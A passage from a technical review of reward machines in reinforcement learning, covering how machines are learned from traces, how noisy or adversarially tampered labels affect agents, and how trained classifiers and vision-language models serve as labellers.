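which means that the current observation and machine state predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. The best policy based on those two things is then the best policy overall. For the cookie task, a perfect machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the second room, and a cookie in the third.

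Estimating these probabilities from images would be expensive, so the method uses a simpler test based on labels. For each machine state u and label L, let N(u, L) be the set of labels that have ever come next. The method looks for the machine, up to a maximum size, that minimises

Σ log |N(uₜ, Lₜ)|,

summed over every step of every trace. With one machine state, six labels can follow *hallway*: the hallway again, the button room, and each of the other rooms with or without a cookie. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the second room, only four remain, because the second room can't be empty and the third can't have a cookie. The cost of that step falls from log 6 ≈ 1.79 to log 4 ≈ 1.39.

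The agent first moves at random for 200,000 steps and fits a machine to the traces. Whenever the agent sees a label that the machine's sets do not allow, it searches for a better machine and, if it finds one, relearns its policy from scratch.

The experiments used the cookie task and two others with the same layout. In the symbol task, the agent reads a symbol, and sometimes an arrow, in one room and must find the matching symbol in another. In the two-keys task, it must open two doors with different keys but can carry only one key at a time. The baselines were A3C, PPO and ACER, each with recurrent memory, and a deep Q-network (DDQN) that received the last ten observations. All four also received the labels.

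None of the baselines made much progress, while the agents with learned machines came close to the optimum in the cookie and symbol tasks. The paper plots the median of 30 runs for the learned machines but the best result at each point for the baselines, so a few lucky runs do not explain the size of the gap. The results do not show how more recent memory networks would perform.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) improved the search in *Learning Reward Machines*. They compared two exact solvers and two local searches, which repeatedly change one transition of a machine. They made 120 test problems from 60 sets of traces, using each set once with a limit of five machine states and once with a limit of ten. Each method had ten minutes per problem. A local search that restarts from a random machine whenever it gets stuck found the best machine, or tied for it, on 85 problems. The better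 exact solver did so on 60 problems, mostly those with small sets of traces, and the original paper's tabu search did so on 28. With the restarting search, the agents reached an optimal policy in the cookie task.

How much a poor machine hurts depends on how heavily the agent uses it. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained agents with DDQN, which used the machine only by taking its state as an input, and with QRM, which also shared experience between machine states. The QRM agents learned faster and did considerably better in the two-keys task, but they were less stable when the machines came from tabu search. The researchers attribute this partly to QRM's heavier reliance on a machine that may be poor.

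Sharing experience is also riskier here than in a fully visible office. If the cookie is in the third room, the agent can't see it in the second, so the experience of seeing a cookie in the second room should not update the Q-values for the state "cookie in the third room". The method skips an update if the label has never appeared in that machine state, which prevents some of these errors but not all.

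The test also ignores how likely each label is. The researchers built a counterexample in which a hidden force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force off. The agent needs a machine with two states to remember whether the force is on. But pressing the button changes only how likely each later label is, not which labels are possible, so the second state doesn't improve the score and the search may leave it out.

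### A shortcut that rules out some machines

In a typical trace, most labels repeat the one before. Toro Icarte and colleagues delete these repeats, which shortens a million steps of the cookie task to about 49,000 labels. They then do not let a label that moves the machine into a state also move it out of that state, so staying in the hallway for several steps has the same effect as staying for one.

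The same rule would have excluded the absurd coffee machine after two traces, because its empty labels switch it back and forth. But the rule also excludes the correct machine for the self-driving car. The car is right to stop for one step at an ordinary intersection but breaks traffic rules if it stops for two, so the same label has to move the machine twice. The rule is therefore suitable only if the duration of an event doesn't matter.

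### What the traces cannot settle

JIRP's guarantee covers only label sequences that the training environment can produce. If the agent trains in a corridor where it must cross the coffee station to reach the office, every arrival at the office earns a reward, and a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 on *office* fits every possible trace. The same machine is wrong in an open floor plan, where the agent can reach the office without coffee.

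More training in the corridor would not correct this mistake, because the search prefers small machines and so drops any condition that the training environment always meets. Similarly, one machine learned in Xu and colleagues' car experiment differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence that the road map allowed. The two might give different rewards on another map.

However, traces can reveal a missing proposition. Without *decoration*, a careful delivery and a careless one can have the same label trace but earn different rewards, so an exact search fails for every k. This works only if the rewards come from someone or something that detects the breakage, and if the learner requires an exact fit. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method would average the two rewards, and a learner of stochastic machines could treat the difference as noise if it allows for enough noise.

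Shehab and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which the learner has no access to rewards or machine states. It is given the environment, the labels and the policy of an agent that already behaves optimally. The policy specifies the probability of each action for each environment state and label history. Every action has a nonzero probability because the agent also earns a bonus for randomness.

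If the agent behaves differently in the same place after two label histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. The method collects all such pairs of histories and uses a SAT solver to find the smallest machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different states. It then works out rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

At best, this recovers a machine that is *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning it produces the same behaviour in that environment. Shehab and colleagues prove that label histories of length |S| · u², where u is an upper limit on the number of machine states, are always enough for this. For patrolling A, B, C and D on a 4-by-4 grid, that is 16 × 4² = 256 labels. Much shorter histories were enough to identify the transitions in three of their four examples.

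| Task | Environment states | Length of histories | Machines that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 6 | the true one, with its states renamed in 6 ways |
| Patrol, with a hallway | 9 | 9 | the true one, apart from renaming |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 9 | the true one, with its states renamed in 2 ways |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements, avoiding a third | 60 | 8 | more than 1,000 |

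In the last task, success earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through the forbidden arrangement eventually leaves the agent unable to earn any more reward. In both cases, the agent's actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random. The learner sees only this behaviour and can't tell the two cases apart. When Shehab and colleagues allowed only three machine states instead of four, the method returned a smaller machine that also fits the behaviour. The learner could have distinguished success from failure if it had also observed the rewards.

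These results assume that the learner knows the policy exactly, and Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a limited number of demonstrations to future work. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also removes the labels, so the learner must learn both the labelling function and the machine. The paper calls this problem ill-posed, because several machines can make the same policy optimal, and it too aims only for policy-equivalence.

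### Conditions on raw observations

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) try to remove the need for a labelling function. Each transition of a symbolic reward machine has a guard, which is a condition on the environment state. Instead of the label *office*, a transition might have the guard 4 ≤ x < 5 and 4 ≤ y < 5. The agent then needs only the state and the reward, which standard reinforcement-learning environments already provide.

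The LSRM algorithm follows the same loop as JIRP, with a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic. In one version, the user supplies a list of possible guards and the solver decides where to use them. In the other, the user supplies only a template, and the solver also finds the numbers. The experiments used either boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each variable, or the regions outside them. To stop two guards in one machine state from applying at once, each guard requires its own template to hold and all the others to fail.

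Krug and Neider tested this on an office of 15 by 11 squares, once with whole-number positions and once with continuous ones. In one task, the agent visits two inner offices in order and returns to the start, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. They also changed the standard Mountain Car problem so that the car must climb the right-hand hill, nearly stop in the valley and then climb the left-hand hill.

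Both versions of LSRM reached the best possible score when positions were whole numbers. They did well but fell short of it when positions were continuous and neural networks replaced the tables. Plain Q-learning and a deep Q-network that saw the last 100 states did worse.

The learned machines were nearly right. Given a list of guards, LSRM found a machine with one state fewer than the true one, which made no difference because the episode ended at the last reward. In the experiment with templates and continuous positions, one true guard was the square from 5 to 6 on both axes. The learned box ran from about 4.99995 to 6.0005 on one axis and from about 5.002 to 6 on the other. The two regions differ over an area of about 0.25% of the square, so the error would rarely affect the agent. Krug and Neider prove that such errors disappear in the limit, provided the agent sees every sequence of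 states infinitely often and the templates can express the true guards.

Each stage of this task has its own reward, which made the guards easier to find because the reward marks the step on which the machine should change state. If a task instead gave no reward for collecting coffee, the solver would have to infer the box around the coffee station by comparing episodes in which a later visit to the office earned a reward with the rest. Any other box that separates the two groups would fit equally well.

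If the user supplies the guards, choosing a vocabulary takes almost as much work as before. Krug and Neider note that replacing each guard with a label turns their method into QRM, and when they gave both methods the true machine, the results were identical. Templates save more work, because nobody has to specify where the office is. But the user still has to choose the form of the conditions and, in these experiments, how many each machine state may use.

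Boxes suit an office whose important places are squares, but not the water world, where the agent touches a ball when the distance between them is small enough. That condition depends on (x − x′)² + (y − y′)², and neither a box nor any other formula in the linear arithmetic that Krug and Neider use can express it exactly. With camera images, a box would set a lower and an upper limit on the brightness of each pixel. An image of 84 by 84 pixels would need 14,112 limits per guard, and a full cup seen from a slightly different angle could fall outside them.

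## Experiments with errors added to the labels

An experimenter who adds errors to the labels knows how many there are and can keep everything else the same. If performance then falls, the errors are the cause, and repeating the test at several error rates shows how much damage each rate does. But the experimenter also chooses the pattern of the errors. Most of the studies below make each error independent of the others, although the errors of real cameras and classifiers are not independent.

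### Tampering with trained agents

In his master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lorenzo Nodari trained agents on correct labels and altered the labels only after training. He used the cookie, symbol and two-keys tasks, in which the agent sees only its current room, and tested only agents that had succeeded in every episode with correct labels. The policies no longer changed, so the errors could do harm only through the agents' memory of their progress.

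Nodari randomly added false events or hid real ones, at rates from 1% to 50% of labels. False events caused more failures than hidden ones. When half the labels contained false events, agents failed about half of the cookie episodes and four in five of the two-keys episodes. When real events were hidden at the same rate, agents failed about one in eight cookie episodes and around 60% of the two-keys episodes.

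The symbol task was much more robust. Even the highest rate of false events caused failures in only about 7% of episodes, and missed events caused almost none. Once the machine state has stored which symbol the agent has to find, later errors rarely matter. But a false reading at the wrong moment also stays stored. In every failure caused by false events, the agent had gone to the wrong symbol.

Well-timed errors could do far more damage than random ones. In the most extreme case, on the two-keys task, tampering with fewer than 1% of the labels made an agent fail about two thirds of its episodes. That result comes from one agent, because the others trained the same way had not learned the task properly. Agents trained with reward shaping failed less than 5% of the time under the same attack. Against random errors, shaping barely changed the failure rate, but it reduced the time that successful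 agents lost in the cookie and two-keys tasks.

### Learning a machine from noisy traces

Noisy labels cause a further problem when the agent also has to learn the machine. If the learning method requires a machine that fits every trace exactly, it must fit the wrong labels as if they were correct. It then either adds states to account for the errors or finds that no machine fits.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which can learn a reward machine that leaves some traces unexplained. Prob-IRM builds on the rule-learning method ISA, and its agent acts on a belief over machine states. Parać and colleagues extended the method in the 2026 journal version.

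The sensors give a probability for each proposition at each step. Prob-IRM turns each episode into ten ordinary label traces by drawing every proposition at random with its probability. It then deletes empty labels and consecutive repeats. Suppose the agent makes one delivery, in which *coffee* has a probability of 0.8 and *office* is certain. In another episode it reaches the office without coffee, the coffee sensor stays silent, and the episode runs out of time. On average, the twenty draws look like this:

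| Trace | Real outcome | Number of draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {*coffee*}, {*office*} | success | 8 |
| {*office*} | success | 2 |
| {*office*} | incomplete | 10 |

No machine can fit all 20 traces, because the same trace appears with two outcomes. The intended machine fits 18 of them, while a machine that accepts *office* alone fits 10.

A program called ILASP searches for the machine with the lowest score, which is the length of its rules plus a penalty for every trace it leaves unexplained. The penalty is larger for traces that appear in more draws. Prob-IRM also gives more weight to outcomes that are rare in the data. Without this weighting, the first machine for the coffee task contained only the rule against breaking decorations, because an agent that moves at random breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee.

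Later in training, by contrast, a skilled agent rarely breaks anything, so dead ends become rare and the search might drop the rule about decorations. Prob-IRM therefore generates extra traces from the current machine and adds them at a quarter of the normal weight. This made learning substantially faster in the hardest water-world task.

Trading accuracy for simplicity can make the learner switch between machines that each miss one way to succeed. Parac and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B. Suppose the penalties add up to 10 and each transition adds 6 to a machine's score, where lower is better. After one visit to each place, both traces have a penalty of 5. A machine that accepts both scores 12, but one that accepts only A scores 6 + 5 = 11 and is chosen. If the agent then visits B again, the penalties become about 3 for A and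 7 for B, and the best machine accepts only B, with a score of 9. Further visits to A can reverse the choice again.

ISA provably finds a correct machine in a finite number of steps when the labels are correct. Prob-IRM could in principle switch back and forth forever, though each switch takes more evidence than the last. In this example, the hundredth switch would need about 500 million new traces.

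Prob-IRM decides when to search for a new machine by comparing its belief about each episode's outcome with the real outcome, which it knows with certainty. The error for an episode is −log *b*, where *b* is the belief in the outcome that occurred. The error is 0 when *b* is 1, 0.69 when *b* is 0.5, and 2.3 when *b* is 0.1. When the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6, ILASP looks for a new machine, which replaces the old one only if it has a better score. The agent then relearns its policy from scratch. Performance changed little when the researchers varied this limit between 0 and 2.

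### What an 80% accurate sensor does

The main experiments used sensor accuracies of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Parać and colleagues explained in 2024 that these numbers are posterior probabilities, so when a sensor with an accuracy of 0.8 reports coffee, there is an 80% chance that coffee is there. The later journal version describes 0.8 as a 20% error rate, which could be misread as an error on every fifth step.

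Such a sensor is rarely wrong on any given step. Suppose 2 of the 108 squares have coffee, and the sensor is equally reliable on squares with and without it. For its reports of coffee to be right 80% of the time, it can err on only about one step in 213, or 0.5%. Even at that rate, an agent that wanders for 500 steps, the longest episode allowed in the coffee task, has about a 90% chance of at least one false report of coffee. The 2% test of *RM-VLM* uses an error rate about four times as high.

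In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy, or the coffee and mail sensors if the agent could collect these in either order. The office maps were random, and the water world had twelve moving balls in six colours. Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with three other agents, all trained with PPO:

- an agent with a handcrafted machine and the same noisy sensors, which tracked its progress with a belief
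- ISA, which takes every sensor reading at face value
- a recurrent policy, which received the sensors' probabilities but had no machine

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noisy sensors | Recurrent policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee to the office | matches the handcrafted machine | much worse than with correct labels | never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail to the office | close to the handcrafted machine | worse still | fails |
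| Visit A, B, C, D | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, declines at 0.8 | does not converge | fails |
| Touch red, green, blue | close to the handcrafted machine | much worse than with correct labels | learns much more slowly |
| Touch red then green, and blue at any time | matches the handcrafted machine | worse than with correct labels | succeeds, but more slowly |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at every accuracy | fails | fails |

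The decline in the A, B, C, D task came from one particularly difficult set of maps. Prob-IRM usually took longer to train than the agent with the handcrafted machine, because it had to find a machine first.

The comparison with ISA is good evidence that noise was the problem, since ISA did well on the first five tasks when the labels were correct. It failed the last task even with correct labels, which the researchers attribute to their training set-up. The set-up gave ISA so many conflicting traces at once that its search ran out of time. The comparison with the recurrent policy is less informative, because that policy failed the office tasks with correct labels too, and only the agents with machines received shaping rewards.

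Parac and colleagues also replaced the belief in Prob-IRM with a simple threshold, in a coffee task where all the relevant sensors were 80% accurate. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent counted every report as true and did well. When the threshold was 0.9, it could not learn a machine, because no report had a probability above 0.8 and it rejected them all. Using the belief avoids the need to choose a threshold. But the success at 0.7 also suggests that much of Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA comes from its tolerance of unexplained traces, since Prob-IRM with that threshold counts every report as true, just as ISA does.

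Some effects of noise depended on how the researchers trained the agents. In the 2024 experiments by Parać and colleagues, the agent stored values in tables. As noise increased, Prob-IRM replaced its machine more often and shaping helped more. Neither pattern appeared in the 2026 experiments, where the agent collected more traces before each search. When all the sensors were noisy, the 2024 version reached a practical limit at an accuracy of about 0.75, and at 0.5 it did not finish within 24 hours.

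### When the learned machine beats the correct one

The handcrafted machine describes the coffee task correctly and was meant to be an upper bound on performance, but Prob-IRM did better when the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy.

With noisy sensors, the agent's belief in the success state can rise without any delivery. Suppose the sensors are 80% accurate and the agent gets a false report of coffee. Its belief in u₁, "carrying coffee", rises to about 0.8. A false report of the office then moves 80% of that to success, giving a belief of 0.64. The same happens if both reports come at once, since this machine counts that as a delivery. Training ends the episode because this belief is above the limit of one half, and the belief-based reward gives the agent 0.64 for a delivery it never made. A single false report of a decoration also ends the episode, because it raises the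 agent's belief in the failure state to 0.8.

Parac and colleagues found that belief moved to success more slowly in the learned machine than in the designer's, so fewer episodes ended early and the policy was easier to learn. Prob-IRM chose its machine to fit noisy traces, whereas the designer chose one for correct labels. A designer with noisy sensors therefore has reason to test several machines that agree on every correct trace, or even a slightly simplified machine. Some of the advantage probably depends on the rule for ending episodes, since false reports could not end an attempt early if only the supervisor's verdict could end it.

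### Longer sequences

Parac and colleagues tested longer tasks by varying the number of places the agent had to visit in order, with sensors at 80%. Agents did well with up to three places, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

They attribute the sharp drop to a shortage of successful traces without errors. If each report the task needs is independently right with probability 0.8, all of them are right 51% of the time for three places, 41% for four and 33% for five. That decline is too gradual to explain the drop by itself. Longer walks also give the sensors more chances to report something false, and the search for a machine becomes harder. For four places, ILASP took 0.2% of the total training time on average with correct labels, 2% at an accuracy of 0.9 and 27% at 0.8, with a maximum of 75%. For coffee delivery it took less than 0.01% at every accuracy.

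The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning a machine than about using one. An agent with the correct machine would still lose track of its progress more often in a longer task, but it would not need clean traces to find out what the task is.

### Correcting the labeller during training

Verginis and colleagues refine the labeller while the agent learns the machine and the policy, whereas Prob-IRM never improves its sensors. They assume that each square has a fixed correct label, so repeated readings of a square are all evidence about that label.

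The agent stores a probability for every proposition on every square and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reading. Suppose it believes with probability 0.6 that an empty square has an obstacle. Its sensor reports an obstacle 80% of the time if there is one and 20% of the time if there isn't. After one reading with no obstacle, the probability falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27.

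The method counts a proposition as true if its probability is at least one half, so this single reading corrects the label.

The agent learns a machine with JIRP, the exact method of Xu and colleagues, using a saved copy of these probabilities. If the current probabilities differ enough from the copy, the agent updates the copy, discards the machine, stored traces and Q-values, and starts again. This can solve cases that no machine could fit, such as the false obstacle beside the office.

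Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy if its labels become correct after finitely many episodes and the episodes are long enough. This holds even with an inaccurate sensor, as long as the agent knows the sensor's error rates and the sensor responds differently to true and false propositions. In one office experiment, the sensor was always wrong, but the agent knew this and reversed every reading. The median training time was 776,000 steps, the same as with a perfect sensor.

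They also tested the method on 75 floor plans of houses, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. With four sensor models, it found a machine on every plan and reached the goal after a median of 40,000 to 49,000 steps. Without updates to the labels, the median was 190,000 steps, excluding 12 plans on which the search for a machine took too long. The agent without updates had to keep randomly chosen labels throughout, so the comparison shows that correcting random labels helps, but it is weaker evidence of how much updates would improve a reasonably good labeller.

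In simulations, the agent's estimates of the labels settled within a few hundred readings, far sooner than its policy did. That speed depends on favourable conditions. The simulated sensor made errors at exactly the rates the agent assumed, and the true labels never changed. Verginis and colleagues leave mismatched error rates and changing labels to future work. Parac and colleagues add that the updates require the agent to return to the same states, which makes the method hard to apply to continuous positions. In the water world, for instance, the balls keep moving, so a place has no fixed label to learn.

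### Errors that repeat

Both methods work better when errors are independent. If an agent misreads a square once, later readings will probably be right, and other traces will outnumber the mistaken one. If the same misreading recurs every time, the method of Verginis and colleagues makes the agent more certain of the wrong label. With the obstacle sensor above, three false reports of an obstacle raise the agent's estimated probability of one from 0.5 to 0.98.

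Prob-IRM would have a different problem if the labeller always mistook a water cooler for a coffee station. Real deliveries and failed trips from the cooler would then produce the same trace, and more traces would not help a machine separate them.

Parac and colleagues ran one test with errors that were less artificial. They trained simple linear classifiers on 1,000 random episodes and used them as the sensors in the coffee task. The average F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are right with the share of real events that the classifier detects, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Such a classifier gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so it can make the same error each time the agent visits a square.

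Prob-IRM performed only slightly worse than the agent with the handcrafted machine, and neither reached the best possible performance, so most of the loss came from the labels rather than from having to learn the machine. The test does not show how much of the loss came from repeated errors, because the classifiers also had different error rates from the artificial sensors and could falsely report any event, including ones irrelevant to the task.

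## Experiments with trained labellers

When a labeller is a trained classifier, nobody chooses the pattern of its errors. It may misread every view of one object, or fail only when something blocks the camera. Researchers therefore compare an agent that uses such a labeller with one that has the true labels.

### Correct rewards, unreliable memory

Li and colleagues tested their three ways of tracking the machine state (Naive, IBU and TDM) with neural-network labellers in three simulated domains. Two are the car at the traffic light and the household robot with three kitchen chores. In the third, Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal.

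For each domain they recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, together with the true labels and machine states, and trained all the labellers on the same recordings. They then trained the agents with PPO eight times per method. The training rewards always came from the true labels, so a labelling error could affect only the agent's record of its progress. The table also includes the gold mine, where the labeller was a fixed list of probabilities.

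| Domain | Naive | IBU | TDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold mine | usually digs up pyrite nearby and goes straight to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs at several squares |
| Traffic light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and does the chores | stays outside | goes in and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

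TDM learned about as quickly as the agent with true labels and ended with similar returns. A recurrent network without a reward machine made little progress in any domain.

In the kitchen experiment, the IBU agent wandered around the foyer, and the true rewards do not explain this failure. The robot earns 1 for leaving the house once the kitchen is clean. It loses 0.05 for opening the kitchen door and 0.05 for each chore it does, and on average two of the three chores need doing. Going in therefore has an expected return of about 0.85 before discounting. Leaving at once has an expected return of only about 0.04, because the robot earns the reward only if all three chores were already done.

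This happens because IBU's belief that all the chores are done rises to near certainty while the robot waits. The belief then looks much the same as it does after real cleaning, so the policy cannot use it to decide when to leave. The policy also had its own recurrent memory, so it could in principle have learned to ignore the belief, but it did not.

More data would probably not have prevented these failures. Li and colleagues kept training the labellers on the agents' own experience during reinforcement learning in the traffic-light and kitchen domains, and the failures still occurred. In the traffic-light domain, the camera faces forwards, so it cannot see a light behind the car, however much data is used for training.

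In Colour Matching, all three agents learned the task, although only TDM tracked the machine state accurately on recorded episodes of random behaviour. The labellers were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and a trained agent can drive closer. The agent moved towards clearer readings in this task, but in the traffic-light domain the Naive agent chose the one manoeuvre that hid the light. A labeller's accuracy on random behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the situations a trained agent reaches.

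Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, as a labeller for the traffic-light domain, with no extra training. They showed it an image of the grid and asked for the colour of the car's cell. With its answers, Naive and IBU tracked the machine state almost as accurately as with the purpose-built classifiers. They tested this on recorded episodes and did not train an agent with these labels.

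### When predicted labels also set the reward

In *RM-VLM*, the predicted labels determine the training reward as well as the belief and the shaping, so a labelling error can change what the agent learns to do. A single open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, writes the reward machine from an English description and labels the images.

The researchers tested these two jobs separately. For the first, the model invented propositions and wrote a machine for each of 12 tasks, ten times per task. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to an expert's. The other six machines were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. Software could catch that kind of fault before training starts. When the researchers supplied the propositions, all 120 machines were equivalent to the expert's.

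These scores depend on asking the model for one small machine per independent subtask and combining the machines afterwards. When the model had to write the whole machine at once from supplied propositions, only 87 of 120 were equivalent. It failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps could come in several orders. For invented propositions, the comparison also relied on the same model to translate them into the expert's vocabulary.

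The researchers trained policies using the expert's propositions, machines and estimates of which labels are plausible, and used none of the generated machines. The success rates below therefore measure the labels, not how well the whole process works from an English sentence to a trained agent.

The agents learned from fixed recordings in three simulators: the grid of coloured shapes, a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube, and a room seen in first person where the agent picks up boxes and balls. The table compares *RM-VLM* with two methods that use the same kind of model without a reward machine. In one, the model judges whether the whole task is complete, and in the other (GVL), it estimates how far along the task is. Each figure is the average success rate over five runs, except that the figure for the loop task is the number of rounds completed as a share of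 those completed by the agent with true labels.

| Task | Better of the two rewards without a machine | *RM-VLM* | *RM-VLM* with true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid: three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: the same, in a loop | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grid: three colours, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
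| Arm: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Arm: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Arm: cube into drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Arm: cube into drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Room: three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Room: six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Room: three balls, avoiding boxes | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Room: ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

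Agents learned little from the rewards that didn't use a reward machine, and on most tasks they did about as well as an agent that only imitated the recordings. In the room, *RM-VLM* fell short of a perfect score even with true labels, so most of the remaining failures there were not caused by labelling errors.

A smaller test suggests that memory accounts for much of the machine's advantage. The researchers took optimal walks to a triangle and then a circle, and checked whether GVL's progress estimates rose in the right order. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow in the image, and to 0.99 when the researchers split the walk at the triangle and the model judged each part separately. Breaking up an either-or question made almost no difference (0.94 against 0.93).

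### The drawer and the window

Closing and locking is the only task in the table where predicted labels clearly reduced the agent's success rate. It is also the only one that requires the labeller to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window. The next table compares the model's labels with the simulator's.

| Proposition | Share of frames where it is true | Accuracy of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
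| Drawer unlocked | 52% | 98% |
| Window unlocked | 55% | 97% |
| Cube in drawer | 17% | 99% |
| Drawer open | 32% | 75% |
| Window open | 36% | 59% |

A labeller that always output "not open" would be right about the window 64% of the time, compared with 59% for the model. The published precision and recall imply that the model labelled the window open on 40% of the frames where it was open and 30% of the frames where it was not, so an "open" label is almost no evidence that the window is open. The locks are much easier to label because a locked handle is red.

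The weak window label hurt performance surprisingly little on the task of opening the drawer and window, but that task is also easier. Imitating the recordings already gave a success rate of 0.60.

The gap between 0.53 and 0.97 also depends on the learning algorithm. Both figures come from an algorithm called IQL. Another algorithm, FQL, reached a success rate of 0.92 for closing and locking with the same predicted labels. The poor labels therefore limited what IQL learned on this task, but still contained enough information for FQL to do well. FQL did worse than IQL on the two cube tasks, with 0.61 and 0.47 instead of 0.87 and 0.73, so it is not always the better choice.

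It is harder to tell whether the label errors hurt the agent through its reward or through its memory, because the version with true labels corrected both at once. Testing an agent with true rewards and a predicted belief, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, would have separated the two effects.

Querying the model at every step would be too slow, so the researchers trained a small network to copy its labels. In the grid, the model was right 94.5% of the time when it reported a proposition, and the copy was right almost always. For the window, the copy was no better than the model, with an accuracy of 58%. The model's few mistakes in the grid were probably scattered, so the small network could not reproduce them, whereas its mistakes about the window depended on the image and could be learned. If so, this real labeller made independent errors in the grid and repeated errors about the window.

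Good labels also took some preparation. For the grid and the arm, the researchers included two example images with each question, one where the proposition was true and one where it was false. For the room, they asked at which frame each object disappeared, then moved the answer to the nearest pick-up action within four frames. Of the pick-ups marked this way, 99% were real, and the labels missed 3% of all pick-ups. An engineer with a new environment would need to find similarly good questions.

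### How much a better belief helps

*RM-VLM* also compares its full belief, which uses the labeller's known error rates and the plausible combinations of labels, with Naive and IBU. In the grid and the room, where labels were accurate, the three performed about equally. With the arm, the full belief did better on three of the four tasks. For opening the drawer and window, it reached 0.98, compared with 0.59 for Naive and 0.49 for IBU. That comparison is not quite fair because only the full belief used a machine with extra states for unlocking.

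A better-controlled comparison used the same machine for all three and flipped each true label at random in two grid tasks. The flips affected the training reward and the agent's memory, but the researchers judged success by the events that actually occurred.

| Chance of a flip | Six objects: Naive | Six objects: IBU | Six objects: full belief | Avoid triangles: Naive | Avoid triangles: IBU | Avoid triangles: full belief |
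| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Naive's success rate roughly tracks the share of episodes in which its recorded machine state stays correct (54% and 63% for the two tasks with 2% flips), because an agent that loses track of its place in the task rarely recovers by luck.

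IBU failed completely on the six-object task at a flip rate at which Naive partly succeeded. According to the paper, IBU spreads its belief over too many machine states because it has no information about which labels are plausible. Keeping probabilities is therefore not always safer than rounding them.

On the six-object task with 2% flips, the full belief still worked well when its estimates of the labeller's error rates were moderately wrong. Success was 0.79 when it assumed half the true rate and 0.77 when it assumed twice the rate. With 5% flips, however, assuming twice the rate reduced success from 0.52 to zero. All these flips were independent, as the method assumes, so this test was easier for the method than the one with the window.

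### Labels from code and from annotations

*ARM-FM* does not need perception because its labelling function is a program based on the environment's source code. The program can read the agent's position or the state of a door directly from the simulator, but it can still contain a bug or define a proposition badly. The grid results reported for *ARM-FM* measure whether agents solved their tasks, which tests the machine and the label code together. They provide little evidence about how the method would work on a robot, which would need sensors to tell whether a door is open.

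*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) trains its labeller on recordings that people have annotated by hand, then treats the labeller's output as correct. In the grid, *RM-VLM* compares true labels with labels from a vision-language model. It trains one classifier on each set of labels for the same 1,000 episodes, then uses each classifier while training an agent with PPO. The final success rates matched on every task, which shows that the vision-language model can replace human annotators when the images are this simple. The results were bound to be close because the classifier trained on the model's labels was almost perfect in the grid. The window would have been a harder test.

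Labels can also come from demonstrations. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) jointly learn the reward machine and the events that trigger its transitions from visual demonstrations, without a predefined list of propositions. They report that the machines captured the structure of the tasks and that an agent could learn an optimal policy from them. With this method, someone still has to check what each discovered event means.

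### Learning the labels from the reward

An agent may also have the reward machine without knowing how to recognise its propositions. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies an agent that knows it must visit, say, a pickaxe, a door and some lava in any order, but doesn't know what any of them looks like. The agent observes only its reward and either its coordinates or an image of the grid.

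The labeller is a neural network with random initial weights. For each observation, it outputs a probability for every symbol (pickaxe, door, lava, gem and empty square). The agent updates its belief over machine states with the same formula as IBU and predicts the reward from that belief. Every step is differentiable, so the agent can adjust the labeller's weights to reduce the error between predicted and real reward. The agent acts on its current belief, records its episodes, and retrains the labeller on them at regular intervals.

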